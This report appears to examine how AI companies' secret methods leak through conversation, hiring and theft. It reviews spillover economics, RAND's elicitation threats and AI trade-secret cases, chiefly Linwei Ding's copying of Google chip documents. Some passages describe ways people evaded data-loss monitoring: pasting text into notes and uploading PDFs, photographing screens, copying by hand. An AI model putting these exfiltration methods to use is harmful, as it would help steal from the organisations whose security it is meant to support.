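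DeepSeek released R1 four months after the preview of o1. This shows that a leader may have only months before a capable rival releases something similar, even when the leader keeps its recipe secret. The four months don't measure how long the idea took to rediscover, because DeepSeek may have started work before the preview.

### How long an idea stays valuable

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that an insight's shelf life can range from weeks to years. Knowing how fast methods improve helps in estimating the value of a lead of a given length.

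The threefold figure is for language models up to 2023, so it does not cover the recent gains from reasoning models. Pilz and colleagues cite a similar estimate for image recognition, where the compute needed for a fixed accuracy halved every nine months from 2012 to 2022, a gain of about 2.5-fold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer whose methods are *t* years ahead benefits as much as if it had 3^t times the compute.

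| Lead in methods | Equivalent advantage in compute |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.7 times |
| 1 year | 3 times |
| 2.1 years | 10 times |
| 4.2 years | 100 times |

The table helps show where people disagree about how much leaks matter to national competition. Aschenbrenner argues that American algorithmic secrets could be worth 10 to 100 times as much compute. He thinks American limits on chip sales to China matter less, perhaps tripling the cost of compute for Chinese developers. If methods improve threefold a year, an advantage of 10 to 100 times would require a lead of two to four years. Aschenbrenner expects American developers to be years ahead if they keep their secrets, and he adds gains from post-training on top of the yearly rate. He argues that past gaps were small because companies published nearly everything. He also points to trading firms that keep their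 edge even though, he was told, an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation.

The opposing view is that a company's lead is short no matter what it protects. In the law article *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) argues against relaxing safety rules to win an AI race. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, and concludes that an advantage gained by moving faster disappears within months. If this also holds for ideas, a leak gives a rival only what it would soon have had anyway.

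The narrowing gap is evidence against long leads, but it does not show why leads are short. Chinese developers could have caught up through published research, their own discoveries, distillation or leaks, and the scores would look the same. The figures also end in early 2025 and compare finished models, which can get similar scores when one has better methods and the other has had more compute. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period has passed, but ideas people carry in memory leave so little trace that outsiders can't easily tell whether he was right.

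A leak also doesn't necessarily erase the leader's whole advantage. Pilz and colleagues reason that when everyone gets the same efficiency improvement, the developers with the most compute still get the best models. The leader loses the extra advantage it had from methods no one else was using.

How long an idea stays valuable also depends on the kind of idea. The o1 and R1 case suggests that an idea visible in a product, such as long reasoning, keeps its value for months. The Chinchilla ratio guided training for somewhat longer, but by 2024 Meta had moved far away from it. A training method that leaves no visible sign could remain valuable until something better replaces it, and so could knowledge of what failed during its development.

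## How ideas spread through conversation and job moves

An idea in someone's memory reaches a rival when that person talks about it or goes to work for the rival. Economists have studied both routes since the 1980s, mostly in manufacturing and electronics. They call it a knowledge spillover when one firm uses another firm's knowledge without paying the full cost of producing it.

### How soon rivals find out

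In *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, Mansfield (1985) used data from 100 American firms to estimate how fast information reached their rivals. On average, rivals knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They had detailed information about how a new product or process worked within about a year.

At the threefold yearly rate at which AI methods improve, an 18-month lead is worth about as much as five times the compute. The four-month gap between o1 and DeepSeek's reasoning model suggests that the most visible AI ideas may spread faster than industrial technology did in the 1980s. But Mansfield's averages for that technology cover only when rivals had the information, not how they got it or whether they could use it.

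Citations suggest that ideas spread more slowly than Mansfield found. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to scientific papers and found that science most commonly took 3.3 years to pass from one firm to another. The same method gave 4.8 years for technology. These delays include the time a firm needs to learn about the work, build on it and publish, whereas Mansfield measured only the time until a rival knew. The time a rival needs to put an idea to use probably lies between the two.

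### Why engineers help competitors

Firms often learn things from their rivals' engineers. Von Hippel (1988), in *Cooperation Between Rivals*, studied this in American steel minimills, which melt scrap in electric furnaces. About 40 producers ran some 60 of these plants. He interviewed managers, mostly by telephone, at the four largest firms and at six others picked at random. He added an eleventh firm, Quanex, because other managers had described it as unusual.

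Ten of the eleven firms said they routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Engineers met at conferences and elsewhere and privately judged who was good at what. An engineer with a difficult problem would call a contact at another firm. If the answer seemed vital to the contact's own firm, the contact kept quiet. If it seemed useful but not vital, and the caller looked like someone who could help in the future, the contact answered as well as possible. Nobody kept track of favors, but people felt strongly obliged to return them. Some firms even trained competitors' workers for free or sent staff to help them set up unfamiliar equipment.

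One minimill firm that generally shared its know-how kept a minor rolling technique to itself for several years. The technique let it roll a shape that no other minimill could, which earned it an extra $140 a ton when a typical minimill product cost $284 a ton to make. It apparently lost this advantage when its production staff explained the technique to a competitor at a trade association meeting. The sales department was furious that they had given it away.

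Quanex, the exception, did not allow visits to its plant. Its managers told von Hippel that their real competitors were makers of specialty steel, who normally kept secrets. They also said they had nothing to learn from minimills, though some of the other firms disputed this. Pilot interviews in other industries gave mixed results. Trading seemed widespread among aerospace firms and makers of waferboard, a plywood-like material, but rare or absent among powdered-metal fabricators and producers of one biological enzyme. Senior managers at minimills usually knew about the trading and approved of it, while engineers in other industries sometimes did it half in secret.

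Von Hippel presents the steel interviews as proof that this kind of trading exists, but they cannot show how common it is. He could check who had invented a technique by asking several firms, but he had to take their word about whom they shared it with. He had some confidence in their accounts because they were detailed and very similar. He also cites a study of the most significant recent product or process change at each of 102 Irish, Spanish and Mexican firms. About 23% of the important information behind those changes came from personal contact with apparent competitors.

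### When sharing pays

Von Hippel explains the behavior with a prisoner's dilemma, a model in which two parties each gain from cheating the other but do better over time if both cooperate. Suppose two firms each have one piece of know-how the other lacks. Let R be what a firm earns from a piece of know-how when both firms have it, and ΔR the extra it earns when the other firm doesn't. The table shows one firm's earnings for each outcome, using two sets of invented numbers.

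| Outcome for one firm | Earnings | R = 10, ΔR = 4 | R = 10, ΔR = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It receives and gives nothing | 2R + ΔR | 24 | 35 |
| Both firms share | 2R | 20 | 20 |
| Neither firm shares | R + ΔR | 14 | 25 |
| It gives and receives nothing | R | 10 | 10 |

A piece of know-how earns a firm R, plus an extra ΔR if its rival lacks it. When R is 10 and ΔR is 4, two firms that keep sharing earn 20 each time, against 14 if both stay silent. Either firm could earn 24 once by taking without giving, but the other would then stop sharing. When ΔR is 15, silence earns more than sharing. Trading is therefore worthwhile when R is larger than ΔR. Von Hippel thinks this is true of most know-how, because a competent engineer could usually work out the same solution given some time and money.

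Aerospace engineers told von Hippel and his students that they freely exchanged most know-how, but stopped when a competition for an important government contract was approaching and started again after the award. Exclusive knowledge was briefly worth much more because rivals had no time to find the answer independently before the contest.

On this reasoning, an AI engineer who tells a friend at another company how to fix a common software fault gives away little. Sharing the details of an unreleased training method gives away more, especially if rivals would need many months to find them. Von Hippel's ΔR also depends on how many firms have the know-how. It is largest when a trade would raise that number from one to two, and a new training method may start out at a single developer.

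In the model, each firm is one decision-maker, but in practice individual engineers decide what to reveal. An engineer may help a competitor partly to be hired there later. Von Hippel argues that this can still suit the engineer's current employer, because nobody wants to hire a person who betrays vital secrets. The argument is weaker when the engineer doesn't realize that a detail is vital. A firm can also lose control of know-how that it shares only with non-competitors, since they may pass it on to its competitors.

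Von Hippel uses the same idea to question Mansfield's interpretation of his own results. Mansfield saw the rapid spread of information as a loss to the firms that had produced it. If much of it was trading, those firms were also getting information back, so their net loss was smaller. Similarly, an AI company that stops its engineers from sharing information may also miss out on what other companies' engineers would have told them.

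### Chance meetings and patent citations

Most conversations leave no record of what someone learned from them, so many economists use patent citations to measure how knowledge spreads. American patent applicants must legally disclose the earlier public work they know of that bears on their claims. If a company's application cites another company's patent, its inventors probably knew about that work. Economists therefore use the number of such citations to estimate how much knowledge has passed between the two companies.

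Patent citations are an imperfect measure of how ideas spread. Patent examiners add citations during review, including to work the inventors had never seen, although surveys of inventors suggest that citations bear some relation to what people learned from one another. A more basic limitation for studying secrets is that citations refer to published documents, so they can show that one company used another's public idea but not that a secret leaked. The inventor might have learned in a conversation that the patent existed, or how to make the invention work.

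Atkin, Chen and Popov (2022), in *The Returns to Face-to-Face Interactions*, matched such citations to location data that apps had collected from about 50 million American smartphones, roughly a fifth of the total, between September 2016 and November 2017. The data did not include conversations. The study covered the area within 50 miles of Stanford University, which includes Silicon Valley and San Francisco.

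The researchers counted a phone's owner as a worker in a patenting firm's building if the phone appeared there during at least 20 different hours in a month. This gave them about 51,500 workers and 18,360 establishments. They then recorded a "meeting" whenever workers from two buildings spent at least ten minutes of the same half-hour in the same square of land, about 152 meters on each side. Some phones reported their location more often than others, so the researchers divided the number of meetings by the number that could have occurred when both phones were visible. They then looked for citations between the same firms in patent applications from the following months.

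People arrange meetings with those whose work they already want to use, so a simple comparison would have been misleading. To separate the effect of meeting from the reason for it, Atkin and colleagues looked at the neighbors of each pair of firms. For Apple and Google, they found nearby firms in industries that had never cited each other and did little or no business together, such as a designer of medical equipment near one and a food service company near the other. If workers at those firms often crossed paths, the likely cause was the layout of the roads, homes, shops and restaurants between the two areas. The same layout would also bring Apple and Google workers together, whether or not they had anything to learn from one another.

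The researchers used these neighbors' meetings to predict how often workers at the main pair of companies would meet for reasons unrelated to patents. They ignored meetings within 5 kilometers of either company's office, because a company might have chosen its location to be near people it wanted to meet. They also accounted for distance, driving time and differences in the workers' education, income and other characteristics.

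Researchers estimated that removing a quarter of the face-to-face meetings in Silicon Valley would reduce citations between firms by about 8%. If a quarter of office workers worked from home, meetings would fall by 17% and citations by 5.2%. Chance meetings seem to matter, because the estimates were statistically indistinguishable whether they were based on neighbors' meetings during the working day, when people are more likely to plan them, or at other times. The researchers suspect that most of these encounters are between acquaintances, such as former colleagues who run into each other in line for coffee.

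A later paper, *Innovation Spillovers across U.S. Tech Clusters*, calls this perhaps the most direct and compelling evidence of such spillovers. But the study infers meetings from phones being near each other, and two people in the same city block for ten minutes may never have spoken. The researchers' results suggested that this measure contained a lot of error. They also could not rule out that meetings changed which firms an inventor cited without increasing the total knowledge that moved. Silicon Valley is known for frequent contact between firms, so the effect may be smaller in other places.

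That last limitation matters less for AI, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters inside the study area. The size of the estimate matters more, because if a quarter fewer meetings would mean only 8% fewer citations, most knowledge that ends up in citations does not depend on people running into each other. But anyone with an internet connection can read a published patent, so conversation may account for a larger share of how secrets spread.

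The estimate for working from home also complicates the case for RAND's ban on remote work at its highest security level, because researchers who commute to an office in San Francisco eat lunch around people from other AI companies.

### Conversations with a hidden purpose

Elicitation is an intelligence technique for drawing out information through a conversation that seems innocent, so that the target doesn't notice. In the steel industry, by contrast, engineers who wanted help asked for it openly. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think AI researchers are especially exposed to elicitation. They work in a field that values open discussion, they meet strangers at conferences who have good reasons to ask technical questions, and many of them don't know exactly which details their employer considers secret. Elicitation can also happen in technical forums or chat groups.

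Elicitation can exploit the habits that make honest trading of technical information work. A steel engineer judged a caller by how subtle the questions were and how likely the caller was to return a useful favor. A well-prepared agent can ask subtle questions and offer a few real technical details in exchange, and will look like an ideal contact.

RAND lists seven human intelligence routes, one of which is elicitation. Adversaries may also bribe or persuade employees, for example by appealing to those who are angry or have a cause. Blackmail sometimes begins with a small favor that the adversary later reveals to have been a serious offense. Adversaries may start romantic relationships with researchers or train their own people to become strong job candidates. They can pressure a whole organization through investments or grants that looked harmless at first. Finally, former employees may share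 what they know for money, for a cause, to help a new career, or without realizing that it is proprietary.

The workshop participants considered human intelligence the most important category of threat. They rated how feasible attack methods were for five classes of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states, on a scale from 1 to 5. The methods they considered feasible even for the weakest class included exploiting former employees and social engineering, which means tricking staff into granting access or taking some other harmful action. RAND defines that class as roughly one person with limited security expertise, several days to spend and a budget of up to $1,000.

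These ratings measure how easily a method could work, not how often anyone uses it. The report does not give a separate score for each method, so readers can't compare the scores for elicitation and former employees or see how much the experts disagreed. The priority the experts gave to casual talk fits the steel and smartphone evidence, which came from entirely different methods. In all three cases, the people passing on information need not have meant any harm.

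### What a new employee brings

A recruit can explain an idea at length, answer questions about it and apply it. It is hard to measure how much knowledge a recruit brings, however, because firms tend to hire people whose work already interests them. A firm that makes heavy use of a recruit's earlier inventions might have hired the person because it was already using them.

Singh and Agrawal (2010), in *Recruiting for Ideas*, dealt with this through a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group. They took patents that inventors had filed before changing jobs and matched each one with a similar control patent. They then counted how often the hiring firm cited both sets before and after the move. The following numbers are invented to show the calculation:

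| Citations by the hiring firm | Before the move | After the move |
|---|---|---|
| Recruits' earlier patents | 20 | 96 |
| Control patents | 20 | 30 |

Citations to the recruits' patents rose by 76, while citations to the control patents rose by 10, probably because the firm was becoming more interested in the field anyway. The difference, 66, is the estimated effect of the moves. Without the moves, the firm would have cited the recruits' patents about 30 times, so 66 extra citations are an increase of 220%.

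Singh and Agrawal estimated an average increase of about 219% in their 2011 published paper, up from 202% in a 2010 draft. Almost half of the effect came from recruits using their own earlier ideas. In the example, that would be about 31 of the 66 extra citations, with the other 35 coming from other people at the firm. Much of the spread to colleagues stayed among the recruit's immediate collaborators. The recruit's own role persisted longer than one might expect as colleagues picked up the ideas.

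Firms gain access to ideas by hiring, but much of the gain stays with the person they hired. This fits Collins's finding that skill in building lasers moved between laboratories with people who had already built one. An employer who loses an inventor may therefore leak fewer ideas to the rival's wider staff than the headline figure implies.

The 219% increase is relative, so the absolute change can be small. If a firm would normally cite a particular patent once in 50 years, the same increase means citing it about once in 16 years. The method also depends on the control patents being a good guide to what would have happened without the move. A firm that decides to enter a narrow field and hires the field's leading inventor might have started citing that inventor's patents more than similar ones anyway.

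In a 2003 article, the management scholars Jaeyong Song, Paul Almeida and Geraldine Wu examined the patents of engineers who had moved from American firms to foreign ones. Knowledge was more likely to transfer when the hiring firm was less tied to its own past technology, when the engineer's expertise was far from the firm's, and when the engineer worked outside the firm's main technical area. Firms learn best about subjects they already know, but a recruit who understands a new subject supplies some of the background the firm lacks. This fits the view that a capable rival pursuing a different approach has the most to gain from a leak.

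Job moves also help explain why knowledge stays in some regions. In a 1999 article on the semiconductor industry, Almeida and Bruce Kogut found that in certain regions, above all Silicon Valley, firms were especially likely to cite important patents that originated nearby. They linked this local flow of knowledge to the movement of engineers between firms, which California makes easier by refusing to enforce most noncompete agreements.

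When someone moves, ideas can travel in both directions. In a 2006 article, Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale found that after an inventor left a place, inventors there cited that person's new work considerably more than they would have if the person had never lived there. They attributed this to lasting friendships. A company that hires a rival's researcher therefore gains both that person's ideas and someone who still talks to people at the rival.

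All of these studies depend on patents. In a 2012 study of Danish manufacturers, the economists Andrey Stoyanov and Nikolay Zubanov instead measured productivity, the amount a firm produces from its workers and equipment. Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive themselves the following year, and the gain was larger when the new workers were more educated or skilled. Productivity can reflect knowledge that nobody patented. But it also reflects anything else that improved at the same time, including the workers' own ability, so the result can't show that the new workers brought a particular idea with them.

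### Applying the evidence to AI developers

Many of these patterns probably apply to AI. AI engineers have professional friends at competing companies, attend the same conferences and often live in the same cities. They also change employers, and sometimes leave together. In 2021, a group of former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main competitors. Much of what AI engineers know is the kind of small, practical solution that von Hippel's steel engineers exchanged.

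The sizes of these effects are harder to apply to AI. Patents describe inventions that a firm has chosen to make public, while the training methods that AI companies most want to protect are mostly unpublished. Secrecy could slow the spread of ideas, because people say less when they know they must keep quiet. It could also make each conversation or new recruit more valuable, because there is no other way to learn the idea. Studies of patents cannot show which effect is larger.

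Even what companies publish may give a distorted picture. Between 1850 and 1875, ironmakers in the Cleveland district of England published the designs and performance of their furnaces as they built taller chimneys and heated the air they pumped in. One economic historian treated this as a case of rivals inventing together in public. Von Hippel suspects that they traded details privately and published them only after the details had lost their value. AI companies that still publish some of their methods could likewise be choosing ones that are no longer valuable.

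Singh and Agrawal's finding about recruits' own ideas may also apply differently to AI. A typical inventor contributes to a few of a firm's many products. Many people at an AI developer work on the same model, so one recruit who improves a training setting can improve the product the whole company depends on, even if no colleague learns why the change works. Whether the recruit's knowledge spreads to colleagues might therefore matter less to the former employer than it would in semiconductors.

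Publication records can help track researchers' moves between AI companies, because papers usually list their authors' employers. But researchers at companies that have stopped publishing, where the secrets are most valuable, disappear from these records. Online career profiles fill some of the gap. Counting moves shows how many people could have taken an idea with them, but not how many did.

A company can count its own exposed people, meaning everyone who knows an insight that still has value, with or without access to the company's files. Suppose 50 people know the details of a training method and 10% of them leave each year. One or two will leave if the method stays valuable for four months, and about ten if it stays valuable for two years. This example assumes a steady rate of departures, but colleagues who leave together to start a company can take most of a method with them in a single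 week. It also leaves out anyone those 50 people have told.

None of the studies estimates the chance that any one of those ten people would pass the method on, or that a rival would use it. If a firm's model improves after it hires a competitor's researcher, the cause may be a method the researcher remembered, the researcher's general skill, or work the firm had already begun. Singh and Agrawal could partly separate these explanations because each cited patent identified an earlier idea. An AI company that adopts an unpublished method from a recruit has no similar reason to record where the idea came from.

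## What AI trade-secret cases show about what was taken

Court cases are one of the few places where details of a particular leak become public, because anyone who alleges theft has to explain what was taken and how. The fullest account so far comes from the criminal case against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer.

### The files Linwei Ding copied from Google

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on software for the data centers where it trains and runs AI models. Part of his job was to make graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most AI developers use, run efficiently. He therefore had permission to read confidential documents about the data centers.

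According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), Ding copied these documents from May 21, 2022 to May 2, 2023. He pasted their contents into the Notes app on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them from Google's network to a personal Google Cloud account.

Google had data-loss prevention software that monitored and logged certain transfers, but prosecutors said Ding's method helped him avoid immediate detection. They did not explain why in the indictment. A likely reason is that each PDF was a new file without the original document's labels or history. File tainting could in principle have detected the copying, because the mark would have passed from the document to the note to the PDF.

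The government's total was 1,255 documents, or an estimated 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. That is about 25 documents a week over the year. At 3,000 characters a page, the text alone would be 42 megabytes, which Google's network could have sent in under four seconds at 100 megabits a second. Diagrams would have made the PDFs larger, but still far smaller than a weights file.

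Investigators needed time to work out what Ding had taken. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) contained four counts of theft and mentioned more than 500 files. The 2025 version contained seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, and mentioned more than 1,000 files. At trial, prosecutors argued that 105 of the documents, about one in twelve, contained trade secrets.

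Each theft count covered one category of secret. Three concerned tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for itself, and the machines and software around them. Two concerned Google's GPU systems, and two concerned a custom network card that moves data quickly between machines. Google hoped that some of the chip designs would give it an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). None of the seven categories covered model weights or training recipes, so the case is direct evidence about how hardware and systems designs leak but only indirect evidence about training methods.

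Ding probably copied the documents because he could not have remembered them. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026) reports that prosecutors told the jury he uploaded more of them when potential investors in China asked for technical details. They also argued that he wanted a better career "than his own knowledge or skill could provide", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). But Ding also used his experience to attract investors, which he could have done without copying any files. He told them he was one of ten people in the world who could reproduce Google's AI supercomputers, and a document he circulated said that his company had "experience with Google's ten-thousand-card computational power platform".

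### How Google found out

Ding was looking for work in China while he copied the files. In June 2022, less than a month after his first upload, the head of a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Zhisuan, to develop software for managing large groups of AI chips. He did not tell Google about either company.

Google first detected a later batch of documents, which Ding uploaded to a second personal account on December 2, 2023, while he was in China. On December 8 he told a Google investigator that he had wanted evidence of his work and had no plans to leave. He signed a statement that he had searched his devices and accounts and permanently deleted any confidential material. He did not mention the files he had uploaded over the previous year.

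Less than a week later, Ding booked a one-way flight to Beijing, and on December 26 he resigned. On December 29 Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference in Beijing the month before. It cut off his access, searched his network activity and found the earlier uploads. Security footage also showed another employee scanning Ding's badge at his office on three days in December when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on January 6, 2024 and found the files in his personal cloud account a week later.

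The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* adds that Ding downloaded the stolen files to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned. Based on these dates, he did so after signing the statement that he had deleted everything.

Google's logs had contained evidence of Ding's copying for 19 months before anyone looked for it. Once the December upload and the conference drew attention to him, investigators used the logs to reconstruct what he had done. If he had stopped uploading in May 2023 and avoided public events, Google might never have searched them.

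### Whether the documents were trade secrets

To convict Ding of theft, prosecutors had to prove that he copied the files and that they contained trade secrets. His lawyers denied that the information was secret, that Google had taken reasonable steps to protect it, or that secrecy made it valuable.

They argued that Google had already disclosed much of the technology in its patents. They also said that more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents, as Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports, and that Google's confidentiality labels were inconsistent. Some of the 105 documents had no confidentiality notice, while Google had marked an image of a cartoon "Confidential". According to the indictment, however, Google limited access to these secrets to employees who needed them for their work, and protected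 its network with two-factor authentication and automated monitoring.

To dispute the documents' value, the defense compared each one to a piece of a complicated puzzle and argued that Google's advantage came from the billions of dollars it had spent on AI infrastructure. Prosecutors replied by citing their expert witnesses' testimony that the documents would let someone skip large parts of a design process that had taken Google more than ten years. Both sides could be right, because the documents might have saved years for a large company already designing AI chips, while a new startup would still have needed the chips, the engineers and the money.

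Ding's lawyer Grant Fondo also told the jury that his client "never used them, he never transferred them, he never tried to sell them". But prosecutors did not have to prove that Ding had done any of these things. The charge covered copying or possessing a trade secret without permission, intending to benefit someone other than its owner and knowing that this would harm the owner. The jury could convict Ding even if Zhisuan had gained nothing from the files, so the verdict is poor evidence of how useful they were.

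On January 29, 2026, after an 11-day trial and about three hours of deliberation, the jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts.

### Why the espionage convictions fell

Under American law, economic espionage means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or a body or agent connected to it. Ding argued before trial that the law could not apply to him because no government had sponsored the theft. Judge Vince Chhabria ruled in 2025 that the law did not require sponsorship, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to prove what Ding knew or intended when he took the files.

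Most of their evidence came from late 2023. In November Ding circulated a presentation citing Chinese government policies on AI. In December he applied to a government talent program in Shanghai, saying he would help China build computing infrastructure as good as any in the world. A Zhisuan memo from the same month described plans to sell to government agencies and universities. But Ding had finished copying the files covered by the charges months earlier, in April. At a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said it was very hard to infer Ding's intentions in April from what he did in September or October.

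Prosecutors answered that Ding could have had the plan as early as May 2022. They also argued that his download of the files in December 2023 was part of the same crime. Chhabria replied that they had never told the jury the download was itself a theft.

On June 29 the judge refused to overturn Ding's theft convictions or order a new trial, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). On August 20 he acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts. He wrote that the evidence suggested only that by late 2023 Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government", as quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026).

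The records of Ding's uploads helped prosecutors prove the theft, but they also showed when it happened, which weakened the espionage case. Prosecutors would have no such dates for an idea an employee had learned at work and remembered.

### The sentence and the appeals

On September 1, 2026, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release. Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. According to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, the standard sentencing range was zero to six months, and Chhabria said it did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. The defense had asked for three months of home confinement. Ding must also pay about $189,000 in restitution, plus a fine that NDTV Profit reports as $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reports as $2,500.

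Chhabria's descriptions of the theft are hard to reconcile. In the August ruling he called it "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), and at the later sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort" (Mint, *500 secret AI files and a China startup*). Ding copied documents steadily for a year, but he also advertised his connection to Google and left the evidence in an account in his own name.

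Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittal, according to *ארה"ב זועמת* ("The US is furious"), an article on the Israeli news site Kikar HaShabbat.

On October 19 the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities connected to Ding (Hess 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They are Zhisuan; MiraclePlus, a startup program that gave Zhisuan early funding; and three companies linked to MiraclePlus. The State Department said that Zhisuan had knowingly taken part in the theft of significant trade secrets or benefited from it. China's commerce ministry objected to the sanctions and said that the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stolen secrets.

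### xAI's suits against an engineer and a rival

The civil cases among AI companies relate more closely to training methods, but courts have tested less of the evidence. In August 2025 xAI, which makes the Grok models, sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI. xAI alleged that Li had copied confidential files about Grok from his work laptop to personal storage, then renamed files and deleted records to hide the copying. The company said it found the copying when it reviewed its security logs, and that Li admitted it when questioned.

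In September 2025 Judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI. Returning or deleting the files would not have affected what Li remembered of them, but the limit on his work gave him fewer chances to use the files or his memory of them. The copied files gave xAI evidence to support its request for that limit.

That same month, xAI sued OpenAI itself, accusing it of hiring away employees to get xAI's secrets. The complaint covered Li and two others. A second engineer had allegedly sent source code to a personal device, and a former finance executive allegedly knew how xAI built data centers so quickly. OpenAI denied wrongdoing.

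Lin dismissed this complaint in February 2026 but allowed xAI to amend it. The main problem was that xAI had described what its former employees did but had not alleged facts showing that OpenAI encouraged them to steal, or that they used stolen secrets once they worked there. OpenAI's hiring of people accused of taking files was not enough to sustain the complaint.

That requirement is hard for an AI company to meet. xAI can search its own logs for what a departing engineer copied, but it can't look at OpenAI's training code to see whether any of it came from xAI. A plaintiff usually gets access to a rival's internal records only after its complaint survives this stage.

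Apple's suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026, concerns hardware, so it has little bearing on how training methods leak. OpenAI later made its own claim about files taken to Apple. Both companies' claims are allegations.

### Photographed and handwritten copies

In February 2026 American prosecutors charged three Silicon Valley engineers with stealing chip secrets from Google and other companies. Prosecutors say the engineers copied some confidential material by photographing screens, which doesn't require moving a file.

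South Korean prosecutors claim that a Samsung engineer copied the steps of a chip-making process by hand. Copying by hand leaves no photos on a phone, but it limits how much a person can take. At 20 words a minute and 300 words a page, copying 14,000 pages like Ding's would take 3,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Copying a single page of training settings would take 15 minutes, and the notebook might look like any other engineer's.

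### Which leaks reach a court

The table lists the AI-related cases in which a court has ruled or prosecutors have brought charges. The conduct it describes is alleged, except for the thefts of which Ding was convicted.

| Case | Form taken | How detected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States v. Ding | 1,255 documents, pasted into notes and uploaded as PDFs | Alert about a later upload and news of a public pitch, then a search of logs | Convicted of theft; espionage convictions overturned; just under a year in prison; appeals under way |
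| xAI v. Li | Files copied from a work laptop to personal storage | Review of security logs | Temporary limit on Li's work at OpenAI |
| xAI v. OpenAI | Source code and other confidential information taken by departing employees | xAI's investigation of employees who left | First complaint dismissed in February 2026, with permission to amend |
| Charges against three Silicon Valley engineers | Files and photographs of screens | Google's security systems flagged one engineer's activity | Charged in February 2026 |

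Every case in the table depends on copied material. One explanation is that people who want to take valuable secrets usually have to copy them. Ding's documents support this, because nobody could memorize thousands of pages of chip specifications. The other is that leaks with physical or electronic evidence are much more likely to end up in court.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the selection effect could be. Suppose an industry has 100 leaks, 20 involving copied files and 80 involving only what people remember. If one in four file leaks reaches court but only one in 80 memory leaks does, the courts will see five file cases and one memory case. Files would be involved in about 83% of the cases but only 20% of the leaks.

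The real rates are unknown, but there are good reasons to expect a large difference. A company can detect copying by searching its own systems, but it may learn of a conversation only if someone who was there reports it. The steel engineers von Hippel interviewed routinely traded know-how by telephone, and a study of trade-secret lawsuits would probably have missed nearly all of these exchanges.

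Some file thefts are also more likely to come to light than others. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases involved some of the same behavior as Ding's, "but not quite as blatantly". He noted that Ding had marketed Google's technology while looking for investors. Someone who copied the same files and kept quiet would have been harder to find, so Ding may be typical only of people who get caught.

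Even cases with plenty of evidence can fail, which may discourage companies and prosecutors from bringing weaker ones. In a dispute over chipmaking equipment, a jury awarded Comet Technologies $40 million after three senior engineers allegedly took thousands of confidential documents to a competitor. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Reverses $40 Million Trade Secret Verdict* explains that an appeals court vacated the award in July 2026 because the trial judge had told the jury that the competitor had to show that the information was easy to obtain legitimately. Federal law required Comet to show that it was not. The same month, the Justice Department dropped a 15-year-old espionage prosecution of the Chinese state-owned company Pangang and three subsidiaries, according to Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*.

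A company that suspects a former employee of passing on a remembered idea would have a harder case than Comet's. It would have to show that the person knew the idea and revealed it, and that the rival didn't find it independently. Many companies would probably decide not to sue. The court records might therefore look much as they do now even if most valuable ideas left AI companies in people's memories.

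## What the law can do about knowledge a person remembers

Trade-secret law covers ideas that people remember as well as files they copy. But it lets people use what they have learned at work when they change jobs. A judge therefore has to decide whether a remembered idea belongs to the former employer or is part of the employee's own skill.

### Remembered secrets and general skill

The only issue before the Supreme Court of Washington in *Ed Nowogroski Ins., Inc. v. Rucker* (1999) was how the law treats client information that a former employee remembers. Three salesmen had left a Seattle insurance agency for a rival and asked their old clients to move with them. The trial judge ordered one of them, Jerry Kiser, to pay $73,306. Darwin Rieck did essentially the same thing but had to pay only $5,969.50. He testified that he knew his 50 largest clients well enough to approach them without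 notes, and the judge awarded nothing for those clients.

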